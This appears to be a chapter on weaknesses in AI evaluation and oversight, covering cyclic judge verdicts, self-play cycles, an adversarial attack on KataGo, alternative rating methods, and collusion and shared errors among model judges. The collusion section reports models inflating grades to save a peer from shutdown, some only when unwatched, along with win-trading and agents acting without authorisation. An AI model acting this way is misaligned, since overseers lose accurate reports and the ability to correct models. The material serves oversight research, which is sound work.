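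### When the yardstick changes the ranking

Xu and colleagues found that most models change rank when the fixed opponent changes. They used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and took their instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark whose leaderboard uses a single opponent. On average, two of their twenty rankings put only 61% of the models in the same position. If the judge's verdicts had been strongly transitive, all twenty rankings would have been the same, apart from chance swaps between close models.

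Yet the overall win rates contained no cycles once the researchers averaged over both orders of presentation. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude-3-Opus 68% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude-3-Opus at the same rate, but it actually won 72% of the time. Gaps like this can change the models' ranking without forming a cycle, so an overseer who only counted cycles in the win rates would have missed them.

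GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% of individual instructions when the three models were far apart and on 8.5% when they were close. Position bias explains part of this, since cycles were more common when swapping the order of the answers changed a preference. But some cycles also occurred on instructions where the order made no difference.

### Cycles that noise does not explain

If cycles were only noise, collecting more verdicts would remove them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven open models and four sets of 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person to sacrifice to a runaway car. They judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

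For each trio, the researchers measured how far the win rates fell short of strong transitivity. They then simulated a model with a single ordering and random noise to see how large an average shortfall noise alone would produce. They assumed only that the win rate rises with the gap between two items, not that it follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

The real shortfall was larger in nearly every case. It stayed larger when the analysis used one wording and one order at a time, so changes of prompt or position can't fully explain the excess. The excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

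Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several orderings and uses one each time, like the judge who switches between accuracy, clarity and brevity. A formula with up to five orderings usually predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering. On the city question, Denver came third in two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings and 41st in its main one, which looks more like confusion about Denver than a difference in values.

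Several orderings don't explain every case. The formula found only one ordering for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, even though its excess there was one of the largest. The researchers also acknowledge that errors shared between comparisons could produce the same pattern. None of the items were answers written by AI models, so the effect may be larger or smaller when a judge ranks contestants.

### Do weaker judges produce more cycles?

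Xu and colleagues ran the closest test of a weak judge, using GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its verdicts formed cycles on 21–23% of instructions, nearly as often as coin tosses would, and the rate hardly depended on how far apart the models were.

Other researchers have compared judges on different material. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare summaries of 30 documents by eight systems. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports rates for three judges. Pokharel and colleagues asked three small models which of two emergency patients to treat first. The table gives the share of trios that formed a cycle, converted from a consistency score for the emergency patients:

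| Material | Judge | Trios with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, judged on coherence | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% |
| | Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% |
| | Mistral-Small-3.1 (24B) | 4.1% |
| Long answers | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| Emergency patients | Llama-3-8B | 2.5% |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.5% |

Cycle rates can be compared between judges only on the same material, because they depend on how close the items are. Even then, a stronger judge does not always have a lower rate. Gemini-2.5 produced three times as many cycles as the older GPT-4o, and three judges of similar size had rates that differed by a factor of almost two.

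*Pair Difficulty Matters* found no strict cycles when six judges each ranked two sets of school texts. Nearly all the inconsistencies involved ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beat C. Larger judges generally had fewer inconsistencies than smaller ones from the same family. In a review of earlier work, *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) links cycles to smaller judges and to complex or subjective tasks.

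Weaker judges therefore tend to produce more cycles, but an overseer can't infer from a low cycle rate that a judge is strong. The rate doesn't predict how repeatable a ranking is either. Qwen2.5-7B produced the most cycles on emergency patients, yet its rankings from two separate runs agreed at least as well as the other judges' did.

Pokharel and colleagues also found that the cycle rate stayed about constant as they added more people. They contrast this with a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced strengths, in which the rate falls towards zero as the number of items grows. But the constant rate is no evidence against Bradley-Terry, because they drew their smaller groups at random from the full set. A random trio from such a group is as likely to be a cycle as a random trio from the full set, whatever causes the cycles.

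Averages can also hide which questions produce the cycles. In Gupta and Kumar's test, each judge's coherence verdicts formed no cycles on at least half of the documents, but on one document Mistral's formed cycles in 17 of the 56 trios. An overseer who finds a question with many cycles can send it to a person or set it aside.

### What the remedies discard

Changing the judge's instructions does little to reduce cycles. Xu and colleagues found that a checklist slightly reduced their number, while asking the judge to reason step by step increased it, even though it reduced position bias. Allowing ties made both cycles and position bias worse. Averaging the verdicts from both orders of presentation reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17–44% compared with choosing the order at random, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

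Comparing every pair of models stops the ranking from depending on a single opponent. With a correction for length, this reduced the number of pairs that Xu and colleagues ordered differently from Chatbot Arena's human voters from 17 to 13 out of 190. The method keeps every verdict, but it averages over cycles rather than removing them. In the worked example, the ranking still puts A above C even though every pair has been compared.

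An overseer can also rephrase the questions and keep the versions that produce the fewest cycles. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, wrote four paraphrases of each of 80 questions and had two judges compare 20 models on every version. The versions with more cycles gave rankings further from Chatbot Arena's. The researchers then kept the 25 of 50 versions with the fewest cycles in each of eight subject categories. The average distance from Arena's ranking, where 0 means the same order and 1 the reverse, fell from 0.068 to 0.056 with GPT-5 as the judge and from 0.083 to 0.070 with a smaller judge.

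The test discards half of the evidence, and that half isn't a random sample. It contains the questions on which the judge was least sure, which may include the hard ones that separate the best models. The remaining half may also contain few distinct questions, since five versions of the same question can all pass the test. When Huang and colleagues kept at most two versions of each question, GPT-5's distance rose to 0.070 and the gain disappeared.

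Deleting individual verdicts is more selective. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, add up the verdicts of several judges and then delete verdicts until no cycle is left, keeping the total weight deleted as small as possible. Finding the exact minimum is too slow for large tables, so they use an approximation. They report that 64% of GPT-4o's tables for a set of programming problems contained a cycle. Each table compared ten answers and so contained 120 trios, and a cycle in any one of them was enough to count the table, so the 64% figure makes the verdicts look less consistent than they were.

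The paper's best evidence comes from using the verdicts, with cycles removed, to pick one of ten answers to problems with known solutions. With Qwen2-72B as the only judge, removing cycles raised accuracy from 61.0% to 68.9% on programming and from 74.7% to 75.3% on mathematics. With three smaller judges combined, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 71.9% on programming and from 74.3% to 76.6% on mathematics.

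Removing cycles may help less when ranking whole systems, because averaging over many questions already removes much of the noise. When Gupta and Kumar deleted cycles from their judges' verdicts, the ranking of the eight systems agreed with the human ranking on one more pair of systems for one judge and one fewer for another, and did not change for the other two.

Deletion discards any result that disagrees with the majority. In the worked example, it would remove C's narrow lead over A and rank the models A, B, C, with no record of the only result that counted against A. Hu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true order with high probability, but they assume that a true order exists and that each judge departs from it independently and at random. Judges who share a mistake don't meet this assumption, because their errors aren't independent.

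The last remedy is to add a cyclic term to the formula. Okahara and colleagues do this with a prior that pulls the cyclic part towards zero unless the verdicts clearly support it. They need the prior because 20 models have 171 independent cyclic quantities, compared with 19 differences in strength. Their method estimates the probability that each form of transitivity holds, and it can place models in ordered groups. It keeps all of the verdicts, but the overseer has to give up a single complete ranking. So far they have applied it to simulated data and to dominance contests between animals. It might add little on Chatbot Arena, where Tang and colleagues found that several numbers per model predicted results no better than one.

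### Consistent judges can still be wrong

If there are clearly more cycles than noise would produce, a single ranking misrepresents the verdicts, at least for the models involved. Finding no cycles is much weaker evidence that a ranking can be trusted, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer produces none. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias.

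In Gupta and Kumar's results, about 96% of the trios that Mistral-Small judged for coherence were free of cycles. Yet its ranking put 13 of the 28 pairs of systems in the opposite order from the human ranking, barely better than chance. GPT-4o-mini's cycle rate was only 2.7 points lower, but it reversed four pairs.

A transitive bias can also cause more errors than cycles do. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, switching from one fixed opponent to a full set of pairs corrected four or five of the 190 pairs. Adjusting for the judge's preference for long answers corrected 17 or 18, although that preference need not produce any cycles.

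This makes some of the remedies risky with a weak judge. If the judge can't check the answers to a question and wavers between them, its verdicts will tend to form cycles, and a filter will drop the question. But if one model's answers persuade the judge every time, the verdicts will be consistent and the filter will keep them, even if those answers are wrong. An overseer can therefore reject a ranking because of cycles, but needs other evidence before accepting one.

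## Choosing opponents when strategies beat each other in circles

Cycles can appear even when the referee never makes a mistake. In Go, the rules decide who wins, but program A may still beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, because each one's style exploits a weakness in the next. A program's rating then depends on which other programs are in the pool, even though every result is correct. For example, in a pool of only rock and paper, paper would look like the best possible strategy because it never played scissors.

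### How self-play can go in circles

Many game-playing programs learn by *self-play*, competing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. A program learns little from an opponent it always beats, and self-play gives it one that improves as it does. But Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that the method assumes that if a version beats the last one, it also beats all the earlier ones.

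Their disc game shows how this assumption can fail. Each strategy is a point in a disc, with two coordinates measured from the centre. When strategy *v* meets strategy *w*, its score is

```
score of v against w = v1 × w2 − v2 × w1
```

This equals the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from *v* to *w*. So *v* wins if *w* lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. Moving a point directly away from the centre makes its wins and losses more decisive but doesn't change which strategies it beats. Three points spaced evenly around the edge beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

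Suppose self-play starts at the eastern edge, and each round of training finds the strategy that does best against the current one. That strategy is always a quarter-turn clockwise. If the score is the log-odds of winning, and the disc is large enough for the best reply to win 90% of the time, training goes like this:

| Version | Position | Win rate against the previous version | Win rate against version 1 |
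|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East | – | 50% |
| 2 | South | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | West | 90% | 50% |
| 4 | North | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | East | 90% | 50% |

Version 5 is the same as version 1. An overseer who tested each version only against its predecessor would record a gain of 382 Elo points each round, or about 1,530 in total, for a program that has made no progress.

Most games combine some cycling with real differences in skill. Balduzzi and colleagues also tested Colonel Blotto, in which players divide a limited army among several battlefields, and a continuous version of the game. In both, training against a mix of past strategies worked much better than self-play.

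Developers now use self-play for language models too. *Stratagem* (2026) builds on SPIRAL, a method in which two copies of the current model play a game and the winner earns a reward. *Stratagem* describes the opponent as improving whenever the model does, which is true only if beating the current version means getting better overall. A model's win rate against itself stays around 50% whether it is improving overall or cycling through strategies that beat each other. Developers have to test it against older versions or on tasks outside the game to tell which is happening.

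Self-play between language models can also fail without a cycle. In some methods, one model sets problems and another solves them. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) warns that the problem-setter may find a strategy that earns nearly the highest reward whatever the solver does. It therefore advises against training the problem-setter long enough to fully exploit such a strategy.

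### Do cycles thin out near the top?

Cycles might matter less among very strong players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy share a shape when their strategies are stacked by overall strength. Each layer is as wide as the number of strategies at that level that beat each other in cycles. The stack is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest in the middle, where many styles counter one another, and narrow again at the top, where skill decides most games.

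"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that very long cycles exist, but not that cycles become rarer among the strongest strategies. The proof relies on a way of playing that nobody trying to win would use. Players signal an identity number with their opening moves, then look up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose. This lets them produce any pattern of results, including one enormous cycle. In Go, a player can signal about 1,000 bits by placing stones on one half of the board, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

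The evidence that cycles thin out comes from samples of players from nine games. For most of these games, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 players from search programs of different depths, including some that tried to lose. They then looked for an *equilibrium mix*, a random mixture of players that no single opponent can beat on average. They took the players in this mix as the top layer, removed them, and repeated the process on the rest. In all nine games, the layers were largest at middling strength. Another game, Blotto, did not have this shape, and its layers kept growing as players got better. The samples also cover very little of each game, since even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, and the Go players used only a 3×3 board.

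Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, found a similar shape in human chess, using databases of over a billion games. Cycles were most common at ratings between 1300 and 1700. But they treated each band of ratings as a single strategy, which hides differences in style between players in the same band. When two bands had no games against each other, they filled the gap with the result Elo predicts, and Elo predictions alone never form a cycle. Few people have very high or very low ratings, so most of the gaps are probably at the extremes, where filling them this way would make cycles look rarer than they are.

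Even if the hypothesis holds for board games, it may not hold for tasks like writing policy memos. Strong Go players may converge on perfect play, which exists even though nobody knows it, but the best memos may not resemble each other. A weak judge also adds cycles by weighing different qualities in different contests, and there is no reason to expect this to happen less as the contestants improve. Some tasks may also be more like Blotto than chess. For example, a debater limited to 150 words must choose which points to attack, and the best choice depends on which points the opponent left undefended.

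### How a poor player beats a superhuman Go program

A program can be far better than people without being close to the best possible player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary played only against a frozen copy of KataGo, which it could consult without limit while planning its moves. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then to capture the whole group. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack because of the ring of stones, not because of any cycle in the results.

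KataGo plays better the more positions it searches before each move. With 4,096 positions it is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary still won 97.3% of games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. When KataGo searched 10 million positions, the adversary won 72%. The adversary is otherwise a poor player, and amateurs who lose to KataGo can beat it, so the three form a cycle. If each won 97% of its games against the one it beats, a Bradley-Terry fit would give all three the same rating.

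Wang and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that cycles largely disappear among highly capable players. Czarnecki and colleagues could still be right if KataGo is far from perfect play. But then the hypothesis doesn't help an overseer much, because the overseer can't tell how far a superhuman model is from perfect play.

Repairing the flaw has proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The researchers themselves tried nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender, and also built a new program with a different type of neural network. After each defence, they trained new attackers:

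| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack examples, December 2023 version | Ring of stones | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Attack examples, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
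| | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of network | Ring of stones | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. For example, *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that more search reduced the first attacker's win rate from 65% to 27%. With enough search, the defender in the nine-round experiment also beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, so it had not lost its earlier defences while learning new ones. It was still vulnerable to new attackers, even though they used variants of the same idea. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

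Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. The program with a different type of network had the same weakness, so the network's design was not the cause. A program that only plays against an opponent with the same strength and habits may never explore the positions in which both make mistakes.

### When there is no cycle and Elo is still wrong

A pool can have a perfectly consistent order that a Bradley-Terry or Elo fit gets wrong. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of games with three players. Player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, and player 2 beats player 3 easily. Suppose the win rates are:

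| | Against player 1 | Against player 2 | Against player 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Player 2 | 45% | – | 95% | 70% |
| Player 3 | 45% | 5% | – | 25% |

Nobody beats player 1, but the fit puts player 2 first by about 77 Elo points. Every pair has met equally often, so an unbalanced schedule didn't cause the error. The fit credits player 2 for how often it beats player 3, although that is weak evidence of how it would do against player 1. Player 1 is the better choice for an overseer who wants to know which model usually wins a direct contest, and player 2 for one who wants the model that wins most often against this pool.

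Bertrand and colleagues' remedy gives each player two numbers, *u* and *v*, and uses the formula from the disc game for the log-odds of winning. If every *v* is positive, the formula can be rewritten as

```
log-odds that i beats j = vi × vj × (ui/vi − uj/vj)
```

The ratio *u*/*v* now determines who wins, and *v* determines how decisively. This fits the three-player example exactly, because player 1 can have the highest ratio and a small *v*. For larger pools, the method adds more pairs of numbers. The extra numbers should help most in games where players differ in how decisively they win, and less on Chatbot Arena, where one number per model seems to be enough.

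### How copies distort a pool

Ratings also depend on how many contestants of each kind are in the pool. Suppose rock, paper and scissors each win 90% of contests against the strategy they beat. With one of each, all three average 50%. Now someone enters a second, identical scissors:

| | Average with one scissors | Average with two scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 63% |
| Paper | 50% | 37% |
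| Scissors | 50% | 50% |

Rock now has two easy opponents instead of one, and paper has two hard ones. Although no player has become better or worse, a Bradley-Terry fit puts rock 144 points above paper, which still beats rock 90% of the time.

Pools of language models contain many near-copies, such as successive versions of one model or several models trained on another's output. These near-copies have an effect similar to that of repeated questions on a leaderboard. If half of the questions test the same programming skill, that skill determines half of each model's average.

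### Rating against an equilibrium

An *equilibrium rating* removes the effect of copies by measuring each contestant against an equilibrium mix instead of the whole pool. In rock-paper-scissors, the mix plays each strategy a third of the time. If a second scissors enters, the two copies split scissors' third, so rock still meets scissors a third of the time and every strategy still scores 50%.

This method, known as Nash averaging, can give unstable ratings when one model beats all the others. The equilibrium mix then consists of that model alone, so every model's rating is its win rate against the leader. Suppose A beats C 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats B 51% of the time. The mix is then all A, and C's rating is 10%. If a few changed verdicts make B beat A 51% of the time instead, the mix becomes all B and C's rating rises to 40%. Overseers with noisy verdicts should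 therefore recalculate the ratings on resampled data before trusting them.

Nash averaging works for contests between two sides, but contests between language models also depend on the prompt. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) adds a third player, who picks the prompt, while the other two each pick a model to answer it. The prompt player scores more when the judge sees a clear difference between the answers. A model's rating is how much one of the model players would gain or lose by switching to it from their equilibrium strategy.

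They applied this to 17 models and 500 prompts. At first the equilibrium ranking was close to Elo's, with a few models moving up or down by one or two places. Then they added repeated prompts chosen to make Gemini 1.5 Pro, the leader, do badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply after 250 additions, but its equilibrium rank was still first after 500. The guarantee covers only exact copies, though the ranking changed gradually when the added prompts were similar rather than identical.

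But Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so its secure first place may partly reflect a preference for its own answers. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results as an objective ranking. The method protects against repeated prompts, but not against a judge that makes the same mistake on all of them. It might even give such mistakes more weight, because the ratings depend largely on a small set of prompts that separate the leading models, and a prompt can separate them because the judge strongly but wrongly prefers one answer.

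A game with three players can also have many equilibria, which may give different ratings. Liu and colleagues needed a rule to select one, and they compared that equilibrium with 128 others. They also needed a verdict for every pair of models on every prompt, which takes a lot of judging.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rates choices without having to select a single equilibrium. It uses a looser kind of equilibrium, in which players may coordinate their choices but none would gain by committing to a single choice in advance. The method looks for an equilibrium that makes the best available switch as unprofitable as possible. It fixes the ratings of the choices that set this limit, then repeats the process for the rest. Several equilibria may qualify, but they all give the same ratings, and adding copies of a choice doesn't change them.

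On LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, this method ranked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro joint first. Each was especially good at a different task, such as programming or summarising. A tie describes these results better than a ranking that depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark includes, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose one model.

Ignoring copies isn't always desirable either. If most users want help with programming, a ranking meant to predict their satisfaction should give programming questions more weight. Equilibrium ratings suit an overseer who has no reason to trust the mix of questions or opponents.

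### Counting who beats whom

Voting theory offers another approach. A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate that beats every other candidate head to head, like player 1 in the three-player example. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two voters rank the candidates A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats both A and B by three votes to two. But Elo ranks A first, because A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins only six.

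Their method looks for ratings that contradict as few verdicts as possible. Each verdict adds a cost of

```
1 / (1 + e^((rating of winner − rating of loser) / τ))
```

where τ controls how sharply the cost changes. The cost is near 0 when the ratings agree with the verdict and never exceeds 1 when they don't. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the penalty for an unexpected result keeps growing with the gap between the ratings. That is why a fit may move player 2 far above player 3 at the expense of the order at the top.

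Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner, if there is one, gets the highest possible rating in the best solution. Their program may miss that solution because the function it minimizes can have several local minima. On real sets of votes with up to 500 candidates, it put the Condorcet winner first in 92–100% of cases. In simulated tournaments, it came closest to the true order when at least 59% of the pairs had never met, which is useful when verdicts are scarce. On seven-player games of Diplomacy, its ranking misordered an average of 8.1 of the 21 pairs per game, compared with 8.3 for Elo.

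The methods can be compared on the two small examples from this section:

| Method | Rock-paper-scissors with a second scissors | Three players, with player 1 narrowly ahead of both others |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Rock, scissors, paper | 2, 1, 3 |
| Nash averaging | All level | 1 first, 2 and 3 level |
| Fewest contradicted verdicts | Rock, scissors, paper | 1, 2, 3 |

Minimising contradictions gives the right order for the three players, but it doesn't remove the effect of the extra scissors. Nash averaging removes it but ranks players 2 and 3 equal, even though player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Lanctot and colleagues argue that voting methods are less sensitive than game-theoretic ones to the exact scores and to which players are in the pool. An overseer with both an unrepresentative pool and noisy verdicts can calculate all three rankings and treat any pair whose order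 differs between them as undecided.

### Building a better pool

No rating formula can reveal a weakness that no opponent in the pool exploits, so the choice of opponents matters more than the choice of rating method. The easiest precaution is to keep old versions in the pool. In the disc game, a single match between versions 1 and 4 would have exposed the lack of progress. Old versions are also useful in training. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) trains game-playing programs against randomly chosen earlier versions of themselves, then uses the finished programs as opponents for language models. An overseer should include old versions of several models, because many versions from one developer would distort the averages as the second scissors does.

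Old versions share many of the leader's blind spots, so the pool also needs opponents trained to beat the leader. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, trained against such "exploiters". The KataGo experiments suggest that training an exploiter can take much less compute than training the program it attacks, and that overseers should train a new one whenever the leader changes. To do so, overseers need to run the leader many times, and they may have to negotiate that access with its developer.

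With a weak judge, an exploiter may learn to fool the judge instead of finding a flaw in the leader. Testing the exploiter against the rest of the pool helps show which it has done. If it beats the leader but loses to mediocre models, as KataGo's adversary does, it has probably found a flaw in the leader. If it beats everyone, it may be a very good model or have found a flaw in the judge. The overseer needs tasks with known answers to tell which.

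Overseers should also publish the win rate for every pair of contestants next to the ratings. A single rating can't distinguish a program that is mediocre against everyone from one that beats every professional but loses to one strange opponent. Overseers should fit the ratings without the exploiters, because the number of exploiters is arbitrary, and report each model's worst result against them separately. Someone choosing a model can then go mainly by the rating for routine work, or look at the worst result first if they expect determined opponents.

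## Guarding against collusion and shared errors

A win is evidence of skill only if both sides tried to win. *Collusion* means that contestants act for a shared interest instead, for example by not pointing out each other's mistakes. It harms weak judges most, because they depend on the contestants to point out mistakes that the judges can't find alone.

### Why competition should prevent collusion

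If the winner of a debate gets one point and the loser gets none, the two scores always add up to one, so any deal that helps one debater hurts the other. A debater that notices its opponent's mistake and stays quiet gives up a chance to win the point. Irving and colleagues' hope that debaters will expose each other's errors depends on this incentive.

The argument holds for two models whose only objective is their score in a single match. But models may have other objectives, and most matches belong to a larger tournament. Some contests also reward the contestants for agreeing.

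### Contestants that value something besides the score

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect another model from being shut down. They report that all eight models did so at least some of the time, without being asked. The researchers had only told each model about its past dealings with the other one.

One of their scenarios resembles judging. According to *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, a model scores 20 outputs from another model, which will be retired if it scores below a threshold. The researchers made the outputs bad enough to fail. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that some graders raised the scores to keep the other model above the threshold. Some inflated the scores only when they believed nobody was watching. Claude Haiku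 4.5 refused to do the task, which an overseer can at least see.

The replication covered five of the models and found the same tendency in most scenarios, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. Models did more to protect peers with a record of cooperation, but they also protected uncooperative ones. When the replicators replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired, four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, so the behaviour doesn't look like loyalty specific to AI systems. Its cause is unknown. Kahn lists the researchers' possible explanations, which range from role-playing to a real motive to preserve others.

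In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected their peers more than larger ones did. This matters because an overseer's weak judge is often a small model.

The results come from models grading other models, so they don't show that a debater would lose on purpose to save its opponent. But they suggest that a ranking is less safe when the judge or the contestants know that the lowest-ranked model will be shut down, because that knowledge may affect how they judge or debate.

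### Trading wins in a larger pool

Suppose four equally good models play each other, and model B concedes every match to model A. All the other matches are even. A Bradley-Terry fit gives these ratings:

| | Average win rate before | Average win rate after | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 67% | 1592 |
| Models C and D | 50% | 50% | 1500 |
| Model B | 50% | 33% | 1408 |

When model B concedes to model A, A gains as many wins as B loses, so the total number of points stays the same. But a ranking's value to a developer may not be proportional to the points. If most of the publicity goes to whoever comes first, a developer that owns both models gains when B concedes to A. Two developers could also benefit if mathematics and law had separate rankings, because each developer's model could concede in one and lead the other.

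A single conceding partner matters less in a larger pool. With 20 equal models, one such partner raises A's average only to 53%, and five raise it to 63%. A developer with many entries can therefore do more damage, and this adds to the distortion that extra copies cause even when every model tries to win.

A model can trade wins only if it can behave differently towards different opponents. It can do this in a debate or a game, because it responds to whoever it is facing. Simple comparisons have an advantage over debates here. If each model answers a question once and the overseer reuses that answer against every opponent, a model cannot lose to one opponent on purpose without also doing worse against the others.

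There is little evidence on how often language models trade wins. *Agent Island* (2026), a benchmark of multiplayer games, reports on whether models prefer certain providers, but leaves the question of whether models form collaborating groups to later work. Outside contests, agents have cooperated without permission. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* cites an incident in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and says they had built a message board and taken unauthorised actions to help one another.

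### Formats that reward agreement

Scoring models on agreement can reward them for ignoring the question. An overseer without ground truth might use such a score because independent models seem more likely to agree on a true answer than a false one. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 58% of questions if they answer honestly, but on all of them if both always say yes.

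Debaters can also end up colluding. In the format that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic is allowed to agree with the proposer. If an overseer rewarded both whenever the judge accepted the solution, neither would have any reason to mention a flaw.

### Shared errors need no agreement

Two debaters may also fail to point out a mistake because neither has noticed it. The judge cannot distinguish this from collusion by reading the transcript. Better incentives can make a model report an error it knows about, but not one it has missed.

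How often do models make the same mistakes? Two accurate models agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for accuracy:

```
similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
```

Here agreement means both models are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability each model gives to each option.

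They applied it to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups, and harder questions explained little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, notes that this second study covered over 350 models and that, on some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among three wrong options would match 33% of the time.

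Kohli measured what this overlap does to a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

```
k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)
```

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges like these could never bring the total above 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the judges had erred independently, and the best single judge did equally well. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. People disagreed about many of these sentences too, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, but Kohli found about the same number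 of effective votes on a test in which judges chose the better of two answers.

Replacing some language models with another type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cheaper and faster "decision models" from two vendors and found that their errors, too, were correlated with those of language models. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. This overlap could come from shared training, or from human raters following conventions that nobody had told the judges about.

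### Does mixing model families help?

An obvious precaution is to have models from different families check each other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why it may achieve less than expected. Suppose one checker accepts a share *p*1 of false claims and another accepts a share *p*2, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

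```
p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1 × (1 − p1)) × √(p2 × (1 − p2))
```

The first part is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is what the correlation adds. For two equally accurate checkers, the formula gives:

| Share of false claims each accepts | Correlation | Share that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

The average correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open models from five families and used a simple classifier to read each model's judgment from its internal activations. Pairing models across families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of classifier, the share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% for individual pairs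 on individual datasets, so an overseer would do much better to measure the overlap between two particular models than to rely on their coming from different families. The last row of the table suggests that making checkers more accurate may help more than making them more varied.

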